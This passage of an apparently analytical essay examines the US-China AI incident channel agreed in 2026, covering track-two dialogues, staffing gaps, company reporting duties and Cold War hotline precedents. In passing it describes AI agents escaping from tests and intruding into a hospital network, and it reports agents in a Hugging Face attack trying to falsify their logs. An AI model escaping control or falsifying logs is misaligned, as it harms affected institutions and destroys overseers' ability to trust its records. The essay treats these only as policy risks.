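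Both leaders also had political reasons to talk. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent said in May he did not think there would be discussions if China were leading the AI race, and that he hoped to spread American best practices and values. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such talks. On this view, Washington could lose interest if China caught up.

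Xi's reasons are harder to document. Both governments want what they call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and an AI dialogue gives them a concrete example of it. The dialogue also lets China take part as one of two AI powers while the United States tries to restrict Chinese access to chips. An expert who argued for the dialogue in Beijing in 2026 was therefore recommending something that already suited the leadership.

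The July attack and the leaders' interests would probably have led to some kind of incident channel even without unofficial talks. The talks could still have affected its design, for instance by showing American officials that Chinese experts also wanted one. That would be useful, but a much smaller contribution than causing the agreement.

### Less access to the Trump administration

Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration has engaged less with track two. That makes a large unofficial contribution to the 2026 agreements less likely, at least on the American side. Beran's team had gone to the dialogues with specific questions. If officials stop doing that, experts have to guess what the government would find useful.

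The move to trade negotiators may also have made access harder. The scholars and retired officers who know each other from military AI dialogues may have few contacts in a treasury or commerce ministry. Asia Society notes that Bessent has a small staff to coordinate all the agencies that will want a say, which leaves little time for reading experts' reports. Fudan University thought the move was practical because the trade teams already met often, but expected it to shift the AI talks towards export controls and other trade questions.

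However, Bessent chose to explain his plans to the National Committee, which runs several track-two dialogues with China. The people he spoke to could explain the plans to their Chinese contacts, but one prepared speech is not evidence that he listened to them.

Governments also influence unofficial talks. Before the September summit, Beran said the National Committee was considering how to use whatever the two presidents said to open a discussion at its next meeting. Chinese participants have less to fear from discussing incident reports after Xi has endorsed an incident channel. The experts can then work out details the presidents left open.

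Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue that includes AI, told NPR that track-two talks can "buy time" and prepare for official ones but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. By that standard, the dialogues were useful in the two years without official talks on AI because they kept people in both countries working on the subject, but this does not mean they were responsible for what the governments agreed when official talks resumed.

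### What the channel still lacks

The incident channel does not yet have a public definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Kyle Chan told VOA that he expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also speaking to VOA, divided possible incidents into deliberate attacks using AI and accidents or unexpected behaviour during research. She wanted both presidents to hear quickly about anything that affected nuclear command systems.

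The choice matters because a government would send different messages after an accident and after an attack. After an accident, it would want to say that one of its companies had lost control of an AI agent and explain how to stop the agent. After an attack by criminals, it might ask for help finding them. A government that had ordered the attack itself would have a strong reason to call it an accident.

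The governments have also not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. The obvious candidates have serious weaknesses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but no power over their release. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out the center's new head in April 2026, four days into the job. China's counterpart, CnAISDA, appeared to have no staff of its own in mid-2025.

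Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who understand the models cannot make commitments for their government, while officials with that authority do not understand the models well enough. For an incident channel, each government could address this by putting an engineer on the same shift as an official who has access to senior leaders. A wider exchange on testing would be harder to run this way because several agencies on each side want control of that subject.

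The channel also depends on companies having to report serious incidents to their own governments, as Triolo pointed out. An American executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to some models before release, mainly to test their cyber abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the order is designed for planned releases, so it offers little help when an agent escapes during training or after release.

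Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test on a Friday night and gets into the records system of a hospital in Chengdu. The company's engineers notice on Saturday morning. If they aren't required to report it quickly, they may spend the weekend consulting lawyers. Once the US government knows, officials have to decide whether the intrusion is serious enough for an alert, find the right person in Beijing and describe how the agent works without revealing the company's secrets. Meanwhile, the hospital has found an American program in its network and told the Chinese security services, so an alert on Monday would look like an excuse.

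The same problem would arise if the agent belonged to a Chinese company and the hospital were in Ohio. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but will last only if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. Otherwise a company would fear that an honest report would show a rival how its systems fail, and a government that received the report might use it to find weaknesses in the sender's defences.

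### The channel as a confidence-building measure

War on the Rocks assesses the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary and non-binding step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. This standard suits the agreement better than arms control does, because the agreement limits no AI system and has no means of verification or enforcement. A channel succeeds if it makes an accident less likely to start a conflict, even if both countries keep building more powerful models as fast as they can.

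Cold War precedents are somewhat encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments added nuclear risk reduction centres. In October 2016, Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

That last message was an accusation, and an AI channel could be used the same way. Washington might demand an explanation for an attack by a Chinese model, and Beijing might refuse to discuss it. Even so, it is usually safer to make such a demand privately than publicly.

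Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiators can come to treat the talks as an end in themselves and forget the practical problem. This could easily happen to the AI dialogue, since both presidents benefit from announcing another round even if nobody has agreed on a threshold.

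An AI warning is also harder to believe than many Cold War messages. If a government says its missile test was harmless, the other side can check by tracking the missile's path. But a government that blames an AI agent for a cyberattack may have to show internal logs to prove it, and in the Hugging Face attack the agents tried to falsify their logs. The Green-Land exercise in Thailand suggests that the exchange on testing Bessent described could make such warnings more credible, because each side would know something about how the other normally checks its systems.

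Some American experts recommend modest expectations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the governments should start with a simple conversation about how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

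That conversation would be worth having, but it would not be enough for an incident channel. The governments could start with the easiest cases, such as an AI agent that breaks into a hospital or a power company in the other country. They could name the offices that send and receive alerts, agree on what the first message must contain and run a drill with an invented incident. Neither side would have to reveal a model's weaknesses or give up a competitive advantage. Participants in unofficial talks have already practised with such scenarios, so they could help write the drill.
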